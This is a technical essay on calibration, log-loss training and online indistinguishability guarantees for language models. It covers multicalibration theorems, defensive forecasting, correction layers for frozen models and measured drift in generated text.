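A model can be far from the best possible loss and still be calibrated, because calibration only rules out improvements that use the forecast alone, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6. For yes-or-no outcomes, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction lowers its expected log loss. If the outcome happens 60% of the time after forecasts of 0.7, changing them to 0.6 saves an average of about 0.023 nats per forecast, but if it happens 70% of the time, any change increases the average loss.

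The result also applies to a single token in a larger vocabulary. If a correction changes the probability of "the" and rescales all the other probabilities in proportion, the log loss of the full forecast changes by exactly as much as the log loss of the yes-or-no forecast of whether the next token is "the".

Neural networks can't easily make arbitrary corrections, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth ones. A smooth correction adds an amount of at most 4 to the logit, and that amount can't change faster than the logit itself. Calibration error then means the largest average of the forecast errors when each is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies slowly with the forecast. If this error is s,

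2s² ≤ largest possible reduction in log loss ≤ 4s.

If no smooth correction reduces the log loss by more than 0.005 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.05. Conversely, if the calibration error is 0.05, smooth corrections can reduce the log loss by at most 0.2 nats.

A model with the lowest loss in its family can still be miscalibrated, because the family may not include the corrected forecasts. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which is a softmax layer for two outcomes. Half the cases are 0s with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are 1s with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best logistic forecast rises smoothly with x and reaches about 0.81 at x = 1, so the outcome is a 1 half the time when the forecast is 0.80 and every time when it is 0.82.

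| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always one half | Yes | 0.693 |
| Best logistic regression | No | 0.424 |
| Logistic regression with its forecasts corrected | Yes | 0.347 |

The logistic forecaster passes the linear tests for both of its features, the constant and x, but fails a test that selects steps by their forecasts. A correction that uses only the forecast removes nearly a fifth of its loss. The identity for the output layer therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. The earlier layers have to provide the smooth corrections that logistic regression can't represent.

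Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply a similar argument to complete responses. They multiply the probability of every response whose probability is above a threshold by a factor s, then renormalise. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s equals, up to sign, the difference between the model's total probability for those responses and their frequency in real text. If the model gives them 60% and they make up 55% of real text, lowering s slightly below 1 reduces the loss.

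### Larger networks and smaller tests

If a test uses both the history and the forecast, the correction must use both too. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider every such test that a network of k nodes can compute. If a forecaster with n nodes has an average gap of β on one of these tests, a network with n + k + 2 nodes can contain both the forecaster and the correction, and its squared error is at least β² lower than the forecaster's.

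The lowest squared error that a network of size n can achieve lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with n. Adding k + 2 nodes can therefore lower it by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, a network whose error is within ε of the lowest has an average gap of at most √(α + ε) on every test.

With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0025, at most about 401,000 network sizes are exceptions. At every other size, a network that reaches the minimum loss has a gap of at most 0.05. Adding a small size penalty to the loss removes the exceptions. The theorem applies to yes-or-no outcomes, and Błasiok and colleagues extend it from squared error to log loss.

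Exceptional sizes do exist in a simpler model family. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of many random bits, and the forecaster may read only some of them. The majority of a few unread bits helps predict the outcome but is unrelated to the forecast. A test that reads those bits therefore finds a gap between forecast and outcome, even if the forecaster makes the best use of the bits it has. Reading more bits lowers the loss, but the gap persists until few bits remain unread.

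Cao and Vempala prove a related result for recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time while updating a fixed-size memory. For tests of one token, their procedure picks a model size at random from a large range, minimises log loss at that size, then does the same for a slightly larger model. If the loss falls by less than ε²/4 (0.0025 nats for ε = 0.1), it keeps the smaller model. Otherwise it moves up a size and repeats. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough, and the resulting model has an average gap of at most ε on every test below a set size. Nobody has to know or search for the tests, because minimising the loss already uses any small test that could reduce it.

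The tests in these theorems are smaller than the model. By the converse lemma, a much larger model with lower loss gives a test that the smaller one fails. So as long as log loss keeps falling with size, every model fails some tests that a much larger model could compute.

### Does real training leave easy improvements behind?

Both theorems about larger networks assume that training comes close to the lowest loss possible at each size. Błasiok and colleagues say that their result assumes unlimited data and computation and doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the method people use in practice. The calibration result rests on a weaker assumption, that training finds the simple corrections.

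Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the equivalence between calibration and local optimality to language models. They then make what they call an informal assumption that base models leave no "easy wins" behind, meaning easily learned corrections that would lower the loss. This is plausible for a correction that a few extra weights could make, such as raising the probability of "the" after "of", because gradient descent receives a signal about it thousands of times. The evidence is mostly indirect. In their experiments, base models that answered questions directly were usually well calibrated.

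They also tested what "easy" might mean. For Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained small add-on networks to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The models tended to be better calibrated where the add-ons predicted this distribution well. This fits the theory, since a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can estimate that confidence before it starts writing. It may not be able to make that estimate if it has to work through a long calculation first.

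A simple correction would clearly improve some systems. Błasiok and colleagues point to an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated on new images. A simple correction could lower their loss on new data, though none could lower their training loss. Post-training on rewards creates a different problem, because it no longer minimises log loss. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can damage a language model's calibration, and that people have tried to repair it with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. Temperature scaling can't lower the training loss when the output layer is at a stationary point of log loss.

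Lowering log loss and improving generated text can also require different changes to a model's forecasts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, whose forecasts become less certain as the generated text gets longer. The usual remedy is to remove unlikely tokens from each forecast. This improves the text but raises the log loss, so log-loss training does not teach a model to do it.

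Log-loss training is probably most likely to leave room for improvement in rare contexts. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the model gives a particular next token a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.30, correcting the error lowers the loss by an average of about 0.28 nats each time the phrase occurs, but by only 0.000003 nats per token overall. Any one such correction therefore does little to reduce the training loss, though a large model may make many of them at once by learning a pattern that the contexts share.

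Anyone with access to a model's forecasts can choose a test, fit the best exponent for its correction on some new text, and measure how much the log loss falls. If it falls by no more than 0.0002 nats per token, the test's average gap on that text is at most 0.01, since a larger gap would have allowed a larger reduction. Trying the fitted correction on a second text shows whether the improvement was real or due to chance.

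## What does the online guarantee add, and could a language model be given it?

The online guarantee still holds when new text differs from the training text. Log-loss training keeps the gaps small only on text that resembles the training text, whereas Defensive Generation keeps correcting its forecasts as the tokens appear. A correction layer that keeps updating could give a language model a limited version of the guarantee with a reasonable amount of computation, but nobody seems to have tried this at scale.

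| | Log-loss training | Defensive Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | New text from the same source as the training text | Any text |
| Tests covered | Linear tests of the features, and others whose corrections training has learned | Every test in a class chosen beforehand, with a looser bound for tests of larger norm |
| Updates while reading | None, because the weights stay fixed | The account changes after every token |
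| Assumptions | The source stays the same, and training has left no easy improvements | Each token appears before the next forecast, and the features have bounded length |
| What the record shows | The gaps so far | The gaps so far, which must lie within a limit stated in advance |

In both cases, anyone who has the features, forecasts and tokens can compute the length of the account, which equals the largest gap among all linear tests of norm 1. If a frozen model's account has length 500 after a million tokens, the model has done better on that text than the online bound requires. But nothing guarantees that it will do as well on the next text.

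### When a token becomes more common

Suppose a frozen model always gives a certain token a probability of 0.02, which matched the token's frequency in its training text. In a new text, the token makes up 5% of all tokens. After a million tokens, the forecasts imply 20,000 occurrences but the text contains 50,000, a gap of 30,000. With ‖h‖ = G = 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound is 4·√1,000,000, or 4,000.

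The 4√T bound becomes useful only after about 17,800 tokens, where it equals the frozen model's gap of 0.03T. On a shorter text, the guarantee allows an error as large as the frozen model's. Someone counting the token's appearances would notice the problem much sooner, because after 1,000 tokens it has appeared about 50 times instead of 20, a difference of nearly seven standard deviations.

### How far the context window helps

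Real language models are less rigid than this because they can raise a token's probability after it appears often in the context window, the recent text that the model can read. As a rough illustration, suppose a model gives its trained frequency of 0.02 the weight of 10,000 tokens of evidence and pools it with the frequency in its context window. The table shows the expected gap after a million tokens.

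| Text the model can use | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| Last 8,000 tokens | 16,700 |
| Last 128,000 tokens | 2,700 |
| Everything so far | 1,400 |

With a window of 128,000 tokens, the model does better than the online bound at this point. But its forecast settles at about 0.048, short of 0.05, so the gap keeps growing in proportion to the length of the text. The gap exceeds the bound after about 2.9 million tokens.

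It is less clear how well real models use their windows. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, hid a short passkey in texts of 128,000 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model that could attend to the whole text found it 99% of the time, and a similar model with a window of 8,000 tokens found it 7% of the time. The first model's accuracy fell to 64% when the passkey was replaced with a long random identifier. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that long-context models can take in far more text than they reliably use, and attributed this to diluted attention scores.

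These experiments test whether a model can find one item in a long text. Estimating a frequency may be easier, because thousands of occurrences provide evidence about it. None of the experiments measured the forecast for a token whose frequency had changed, so they don't show how much of the 30,000 a real model would remove.

### Competing with the best of N forecasters

Online learning offers another way to adapt. Suppose N forecasters each produce a next-token distribution at every step. A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each forecaster a weight of 1/N, and it forecasts the weighted average of their distributions. After each token, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster assigned to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

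The probability that the mixture gives to a whole text is then the average of the N forecasters' probabilities for that text. This average is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking negative logarithms gives

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the best forecaster + ln N.

Regret is the extra loss relative to the best forecaster. With a million forecasters, it is at most 13.8 nats in total, however long the text and whatever its source.

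In the shift example, we could mix the frozen model with a copy that gives the token a probability of 0.05. The copy's log loss is lower by an average of 0.0163 nats per token, so after about 280 tokens its weight is typically 100 times the frozen model's. The mixture's total log loss is never more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above that of the better of the two.

### Low regret can hide a large gap

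Suppose that after the first million tokens the text changes back, and the token's frequency returns to 0.02. By then, the copy is ahead by about 16,300 nats. The frozen model now gains only 0.0121 nats per token on the copy, so it needs another 1.34 million tokens to catch up. Until then, the mixture keeps forecasting about 0.05 for a token that appears 2% of the time.

When the two forecasters have equal total loss, the mixture's total loss is within 0.69 nats of theirs. But the mixture has predicted about 40,000 more occurrences than the text contains, while the online bound on this error is about 6,100 for a text of this length. The regret bound compares the mixture only with forecasters that use one rule throughout, and neither of them had a low loss on the whole text.

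To rule out such errors, the mixture must also compete with corrected versions of its own forecasts. Vovk (2007) shows how to do this for yes-or-no outcomes in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*. His "second-guessing" experts see the learner's forecast and adjust it to produce their own. For example, one expert might moderate a person's forecasts because people tend to state probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With K such experts, a defensive forecaster can keep its total log loss at most ln K above that of each expert, if their advice depends continuously on its forecast.

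This leads to a bound on the gaps. For each test with scores between 0 and 1, include two experts who tilt the forecast with a small exponent a, one making high-scoring outcomes less probable and the other more probable. If the test has an average gap of b, one of these experts lowers the log loss by at least ab − a²/8 per step, by the inequality from the previous section. Vovk's theorem limits the total reduction to ln K. With the best choice of a,

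total gap ≤ √(T·ln K / 2).

For 1,000 tests over a million steps, K is 2,000 and the bound is about 1,950. The list of experts can also include ordinary forecasters, so the same forecasts can have low regret and small gaps. But Vovk's proof covers only two outcomes, and the forecaster has to consult every expert at every step.

### Updating the weights on revealed text

A language model can also adapt by continuing to train on the text it reads. In dynamic evaluation, the older form of this idea, the model forecasts a token, receives the actual token, and takes a gradient step on its log loss before forecasting the next one. The model forecasts each token before updating on it, so its score is prequential in Dawid's sense. Newer methods, called test-time training, also prepare the model for these updates.

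Tandon and colleagues' version updates after about every 1,000 tokens and changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network. During training, it treats each text as a test text and minimises the loss after the updates. In a small experiment on networks without attention, ordinary dynamic evaluation hardly helped, but a network trained this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

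In a model with 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens, the method lowered log loss from 2.827 to 2.805. If the two models' probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 100, the converse lemma from the previous section implies that the original model has an average gap of at least 0.0024 on some test. At 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter version had a lower loss than full attention and ran 2.7 times faster, but it found the passkey only 6% of the time. Its weights kept information that was useful for prediction in general but lost the exact details.

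Other versions do better at retrieval. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters that kept over 90% accuracy on a passkey test with inputs eight times their training length. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) adapted four released models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After some further pretraining, the models adjust selected weights to each prompt and restore them after the answer. Scores on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points.

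These results show that updating on revealed text can improve a model, but they don't bound the gaps. The log loss isn't convex in the weights of the inner layers, so the usual guarantees for online gradient descent don't apply. The experiments also measured loss and task accuracy, not whether token frequencies matched the forecasts.

### A correction layer for a frozen model

The mathematics is simpler if the model stays frozen and only an added output layer learns. Let q_t be the frozen model's forecast. Let s_j be token j's score in the account, its past shortfall weighted by how similar the earlier histories were to the present one. The layer then forecasts

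μ_t(j) = q_t(j) · exp(η·s_j) / Z_t,

where η sets the speed of learning and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the same as adding an output layer with all its weights at zero and taking a gradient step of size η after each token, because the gradient of the log loss contains the same terms as the account.

The layer meets a bound on every text. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that η times the cross term s·(y_t − μ_t) equals

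ln( μ_t(y_t)/q_t(y_t) ) − KL(μ_t‖q_t),

which is at most −ln q_t(y_t), the frozen model's log loss at that step. The argument for Defensive Generation then limits the length of the account to

√( 2T·(ℓ/η + G) ),

where ℓ is the frozen model's average log loss on the text. The standard analysis of online gradient descent also limits the extra log loss, relative to the frozen model, to ηG per token. The table assumes that ℓ = 3, ‖h‖ = G = 1 and the text has a million tokens.

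| Learning speed η | Largest possible gap | Largest possible extra log loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7,900 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 24,500 | 0.01 |

Fast learning therefore tightens the worst-case bound on the gaps but loosens the worst-case bound on the log loss. In the shift example, the token's logit needs to rise by about 0.95 to move the forecast from 0.02 to 0.05. Each unit of gap raises the logit by η, so even with η = 0.01 the gap should level off at about 95. The frozen model reaches that gap after about 3,200 tokens.

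Starting from a trained model also avoids the main weakness of defensive forecasting from scratch. With few features, the layer makes crude corrections, but it applies them to forecasts that already reflect what the model has learned about language.

The layer's tests can take the frozen model's forecast as input, because that forecast is a function of the history. But the bound doesn't cover tests that depend on the corrected forecast μ_t. With two outcomes, such tests add little computation, since the binary search, as Perdomo and Recht note, takes time roughly proportional to the number of features. With a whole vocabulary, such tests require the search in Defensive Generation, which takes much more computation.

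### The Defensive Booster

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, August 2026) showed how well defensive corrections can work for yes-or-no outcomes. Boosting combines many weak predictors into a stronger one. The Defensive Booster both competes with the best weighted sum of the weak predictors and drives the classification error towards zero when some weak predictor beats guessing however the data are reweighted, while existing online methods do only one or the other.

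The algorithm tests whether the forecast errors correlate with any weak predictor and whether they correlate with the forecasts themselves. At each step, it combines the two tests into a function that is linear in the forecast, so it can find the defensive forecast directly, without a binary search.

On any sequence, a forecaster that passes both tests has a Brier score close to that of the best weighted sum. Passing the first test also gives the classification guarantee. Suppose we weight each step by the size of its forecast error. If the errors stay large, the weights are spread over many steps, and no weak predictor does noticeably better than guessing on the weighted data. That contradicts the assumption that some weak predictor always beats guessing, so the errors must become small.

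Noarov and Roth compared the method with online gradient boosting, three methods of the second kind, and a combination of all four. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on four real data streams.

| Data | Defensive Booster | Gradient boosting | Best of the other three | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.0800 | 0.0791 | 0.1026 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity prices | 0.0772 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
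| Flight delays | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2354 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

The Defensive Booster was clearly best on two streams and close to the best on the others. It trains one learner, whereas each of the four separate methods trains 100 and takes 20 to 66 times as long per step.

A second version gives similar guarantees on every interval of the data, up to logarithmic factors, which would be valuable for text that changes topic. A bound on the whole text allows an account of length 4,000 after a million tokens and about the same length in the opposite direction 10,000 tokens later, so the gap over those 10,000 tokens could be about 8,000. The interval version rules this out for long enough intervals by running learners that start at different times. On sensor data with deliberate shifts, it had lower errors than the basic version for four of five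 kinds of shift and about the same for the fifth.

For a language model, the yes-or-no outcome could be whether the next token is a particular one, or whether it closes a quotation. If the frozen model's own probability is one of the weak predictors, the corrected forecast will have a Brier score at most slightly worse than the model's. This is difficult to scale up because a separate booster for each token in the vocabulary would produce 100,000 probabilities that needn't add up to one, and rescaling them would change the forecasts that had passed the tests.

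### Calibrating the whole distribution

A more ambitious goal is to calibrate the full next-token distribution within many groups of histories, adding up the errors over every distinct forecast. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) uses next-token prediction as its example of this problem. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the worst-case average error after T predictions shrinks only as T^(−1/(n+1)), ignoring logarithms. At that rate, halving the error with n = 100,000 would take 2^100,001 times as much text.

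The algorithm does better when the true outcome distributions all lie in a space of low dimension. If that dimension is s, the average error is about (n/T)^(1/(s+2)), again ignoring logarithms and constants. The table shows how much text would then bring the error down to 0.1.

| Dimension s | Tokens needed with n = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same distribution at every step) | 10^7 |
| 1 | 10^8 |
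| 10 | 10^17 |

Natural text probably doesn't have a small s. If 1,000 different tokens are each almost certain at some point in a text, the next-token distributions at those 1,000 points alone span about 999 dimensions.

The algorithm is based on swap regret, a stricter form of regret. Swap regret measures how much the log loss would have fallen if one forecast had been replaced with another at every step that used it. The reduction equals the number of those steps times the difference between two KL divergences, the one from the observed frequencies to the old forecast minus the one from the observed frequencies to the new forecast. If the new forecast is close to the observed frequencies and the reduction is small, the old forecast must have been close to them too. A low-regret mixture like the one above doesn't necessarily have low swap regret.

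To find good replacements, the algorithm averages past outcomes over long blocks of steps. Its first forecast is uniform over the vocabulary, and it adds a second after at least 1,024·n·L steps, where L is a logarithmic factor. Even with L = 1, a forecaster with a vocabulary of 100,000 would give every token the same probability for the first 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that their rate is nearly the best possible for each s, so a better algorithm of this kind could improve the constants but not the dependence on s.

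### The cost with 100,000 tokens

The memory and computation that Defensive Generation needs depend mainly on the tests' inputs. If the frozen model summarises each history in 4,096 numbers, an account with a row for each number and a column for each of 100,000 tokens has about 410 million entries. That is as large as the model's own output layer and takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing all the scores and updating the account each take about as much work as running the output layer once more. The correction layer needs nothing else, so it adds a moderate amount of memory and computation for a model with billions of weights.

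If the tests can also read all 100,000 forecast probabilities, as in one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, the account grows to about 10 billion entries, or 42 gigabytes. The larger problem is the computation needed to find the forecast. At step 1,000, the gradient method tries about a million candidates, each requiring about 10 billion multiplications. The total, 10^16, is roughly a million times the work a 10-billion-weight model does per token, and it grows with the square of the step number. The ellipsoid method largely avoids that growth, but its textbook form needs about d² rounds and updates a d-by-d matrix in each. With d = 100,000, that is about 10^20 operations per token. These are rough estimates, since the published bounds establish only that the computation is polynomial in d.

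Restricting the tests makes the problem much smaller. If they cover only 1,000 features and 1,000 tokens, with all other tokens in one group, the record needs only about a million entries. Tests that depend on the corrected forecast would still require a search, but in 1,001 dimensions instead of 100,000.

A single conversation with a deployed chatbot would also contain too little text for the guarantee to help. After 2,000 revealed tokens, the bound on the average gap is 0.09 for ‖h‖ = G = 1, and the chatbot's own replies don't count as revealed text. A provider could apply the guarantee across a long stream of documents, since it allows the histories to restart. Errors on one customer's documents could then cancel errors on another's, unless some feature distinguished the two.

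No published experiment appears to have applied an online indistinguishability guarantee to a language model at scale. Farina and Perdomo's paper contains no experiments, and Noarov and Roth used tabular, sensor and synthetic data. The correction layer would be the easiest place to start. An experimenter could freeze an open model, run the layer on text from a field or period that the training data didn't cover, and compare the lengths of the two accounts and the two log losses.

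## If each next token passes, does generated text pass too?

Generated text doesn't automatically pass. A model can pass simple single-token tests on real text and still produce long passages that are easy to recognise as machine output. Success on single tokens extends to whole passages only if the tests also depend on how the model would continue after each token. Even then, small errors can add up over a passage.

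### Every model passes on its own text

Farina and Perdomo note in a thought experiment that when the revealed tokens are a model's own samples, the gap on any test is only about √T, the size that chance produces. This is true of every model, however bad. For example, a model that always gives 100,000 tokens equal probability writes gibberish, but the probabilities it forecasts for each token of that gibberish are exactly right.

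The standard is therefore informative about a model only when someone else produces the text. Suppose a user writes 2,000 tokens of a conversation and a chatbot writes 8,000, and some test has an average gap of 0.05 on the user's tokens. An auditor who scored all 10,000 tokens would find an average gap of about 0.01, because the chatbot's tokens contribute only random variation. The auditor should score only the user's tokens, although the histories before them can include the chatbot's replies.

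A program can fail on its own text if it doesn't sample from the forecasts under test. Many programs remove the least likely tokens before sampling. If the removed tokens have a total probability of 5% at each step, the expected number of them in a text of 1,000 tokens is 50. A test that counts them will find none, which is about seven standard deviations below the expected number.

### When forecasts influence the text

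Sometimes other people write the text, but the forecasts influence what they write. When a phone keyboard suggests a word, the person typing is more likely to use it. Researchers call such forecasts performative, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people can react to a forecast in ways that make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them on average, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts.

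Perdomo shows that when the outcome is a single number, online algorithms like those in the earlier sections can efficiently find forecasts that pass the tests. The outcome may depend on the forecast in any way, even with sudden jumps. But passing the tests is less of an achievement when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose users follow the keyboard so that a word appears with exactly the probability the keyboard gave it. Every forecast then passes every test, but a forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass all bounded tests and still have the largest squared error available. Free-running generation is the extreme case, in which the forecast alone determines the chance of each token.

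### Replacing real tokens one at a time

To learn anything about generated text, we have to compare it with text from another source. Cryptographers faced a similar problem with programs that generate random-looking bits. Such a program passes the next-bit test if nobody with reasonable computing power can predict any bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that bits that pass this test also pass every other efficient test, including tests that read the whole sequence.

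The proof uses what cryptographers call a hybrid argument, which also works for language models. It starts with a real history and a test that reads the next k tokens and scores them between 0 and 1. For example, the test might give a 1 if a quotation open at the start closes within k tokens. The argument then uses k + 1 versions of the passage, numbered 0 to k. In version j, the first j tokens are real and the model generates the rest, so version 0 is entirely generated and version k is entirely real.

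Versions j − 1 and j share the same first j − 1 real tokens. They differ in whether token j is real or sampled, and in both versions the model then generates the remaining tokens. The difference between their expected scores is therefore the gap on a single-token test. This test, which I will call a look-ahead test, gives each candidate token the average score the passage would get if the model continued from there. In the quotation example, a token's score is the probability that the model would close the quotation in time.

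Adding up the k differences gives

gap over k tokens ≤ gap of look-ahead test 1 + … + gap of look-ahead test k.

If each look-ahead test has an average gap of at most ε, the k-token test has an average gap of at most kε. This holds wherever the real text came from, as long as the model gives a forecast after every history, including those that never occurred.

Errors can add up almost this fast. Suppose real text contains no misspellings and a model misspells 1% of its tokens. A test that checks whether a passage contains a misspelling then has a gap of 0.01 for one token, 0.096 for ten and 0.63 for a hundred.

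Conversely, if a test can always tell 1,000 generated tokens from real ones, at least one of its look-ahead tests must have an average gap of 0.001 or more on real histories. Long-range failures therefore always come with errors in the single-token forecasts, but those errors can be very small.

Look-ahead tests are harder to run for language models than in Yao's setting, where the ideal sequence is a series of fair coin tosses and a test can finish the passage by tossing coins. For a language model, the test has to run the model, probably many times, to estimate each average. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee doesn't cover look-ahead tests, because they need forecasts after other histories. Even if it did, longer passages would need much more text. With ‖h‖ = G = 1, a gap of 0.1 takes 1,600 tokens for single tokens but would take 16 million for passages of 100 tokens, because each look-ahead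 test would need a gap of at most 0.001.

### Cao and Vempala's theorem

Cao and Vempala proved that minimising log loss can be enough to pass tests of k tokens, even if nobody knows what the tests are. Their result for single tokens is in the earlier section on log loss.

They assume that documents of n tokens come from a fixed source. A k-token test d reads a history and the k tokens after it, and returns 0 or 1. For every position in a real document, they keep the real history and compare the model's next k tokens with the document's. The test's advantage α is

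α = average of ( expected d on k generated tokens − d on the k real tokens ),

where the average covers all positions and real documents. A model is ε-indistinguishable if no test up to a certain size has an advantage larger than ε in either direction. For example, a test that checks the grammar of four or more tokens can easily detect a model that predicts each word only from the previous two.

The correction for single tokens also works for whole continuations. It multiplies the probability of each sequence s of k tokens by exp(−α·d(s)) and then rescales the probabilities. Neighbouring windows of k tokens overlap, so the model can't apply the correction to all of them independently. Cao and Vempala therefore sort the windows into k groups by their starting positions, so that the windows within each group don't overlap. At least one group has an advantage of α or more, and correcting that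 group lowers the KL divergence for the whole document by at least

α²n / 4k.

For a test of k tokens, the log loss per token falls by at least α²/(4k). With α = 0.1, this minimum is 0.0025 nats for a test of one token and 0.000025 nats for a test of 100, because the longer test gives one correction for every 100 tokens.

As with single tokens, minimising the loss uses such corrections automatically, because a slightly larger network can contain them. The procedure again compares two neighbouring model sizes, but now keeps the smaller model only if the larger one lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k.

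A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of d tokens starts with a loss of ln d. Loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by ε²/4k at most 4k·ln(d)/ε² times, and at most that many sizes can fail the check. The procedure picks its first size at random from a range ten times as long, so it stops after two sizes with probability at least 0.9.

### How large and how slow the model may be

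For a fixed vocabulary and tests of size ℓ, the model needs on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes. This number doesn't depend on the length of the document and grows only polynomially with k, but it is still enormous. With k = 10, ε = 0.1, ℓ = 1,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula in the procedure gives networks of between 4 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁵ nodes.

The running time is much worse, because it grows exponentially with k. A language model outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but the correction applies to whole sequences of k tokens. To correct the probability of a next token, the network has to go through every possible k-token continuation and add up the corrected probabilities of those that start with that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ continuations of length three. Each further correction multiplies the running time, and the number of corrections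 grows with k/ε². Even with an alphabet of two symbols, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the procedure allows the network more than 10^13,000 steps per token.

These are upper limits, and a real model might need far less. But Cao and Vempala argue that some sources require a very long running time. Suppose each document is a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small test can multiply the factors and check that they are prime. To pass, the model has to factor the number, which researchers believe is intractable. For sources with more convenient structure, a network might be able to add up the continuations without listing them.

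The theorem also covers only recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are Transformers, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible within the size and time limits. Every window starts from genuine text, so if k = 100, the theorem does not cover the 101st generated token, whose history already contains 100 generated tokens. Covering a passage of 1,000 tokens requires k = 1,000.

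Pinsker's inequality, by contrast, applies to any model and to tests of any complexity. For k tokens, it limits the advantage to √(kδ/2), where δ is the excess log loss in nats per token.

| Excess log loss δ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

This bound grows with √k, more slowly than the hybrid argument's kε, but it still depends on the unknown excess log loss.

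### Early evidence of drift

To test whether generated text resembles real text in practice, researchers have compared a model's log loss on real text with the average entropy of its forecasts as it generates. A forecast's entropy is the expected log loss at that step if the next token is drawn from the forecast. If generated text were statistically like real text, the two numbers would match, and the model would be "entropy calibrated".

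Log-loss training can produce this match on the training text, but only for forecasts made after real histories. During generation, the forecasts follow histories the model wrote.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on newspaper articles but 61.2 at the 700th word of its own generations, averaged over more than 500 generations. These figures correspond to a loss of 3.17 nats on the articles and an entropy of 4.11 nats on the generated text. Three other models of the time also had higher perplexity on their own generations, including a recurrent network that went from 58.3 to 93.1.

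They also proved a worst-case bound. For a model with an excess log loss of ε per token, a vocabulary of M words and texts of T words, the difference between log loss and entropy per word is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T),

after mixing in a tiny uniform component so that no text has zero probability. With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, the bound is 15.3 nats. The entropy of a forecast over 50,000 words can't exceed 10.8 nats, so the bound allows any amount of drift.

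An example from Braverman and colleagues shows that such drift is possible. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each step it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random words. With T = 1,000, this raises its loss on real text by about 0.001 nats per token. But 63% of generated texts of 1,000 tokens switch, and on average about 37% of the tokens are random. No ordinary single-token test would show a gap much above 0.001.

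### Does drift shrink in larger models?

Cao, Valiant and Liang measured drift in four families of base models: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, then had it generate up to 1,024 more. They used 5,000 examples from each of the three datasets.

The log loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy on generated text kept rising. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. In samples of one model's Wikipedia text, passages with very high entropy were incoherent, and those with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data. The passages in between were the best.

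The drift followed a power law in model size. If the exponent is −0.35, a model ten times larger has 55% less calibration error. If it is −0.13, the reduction is 26%, and halving the error takes a model about 200 times larger.

| | Wikipedia | Stories | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Exponent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |
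| Exponent predicted from rare tokens | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.33 |

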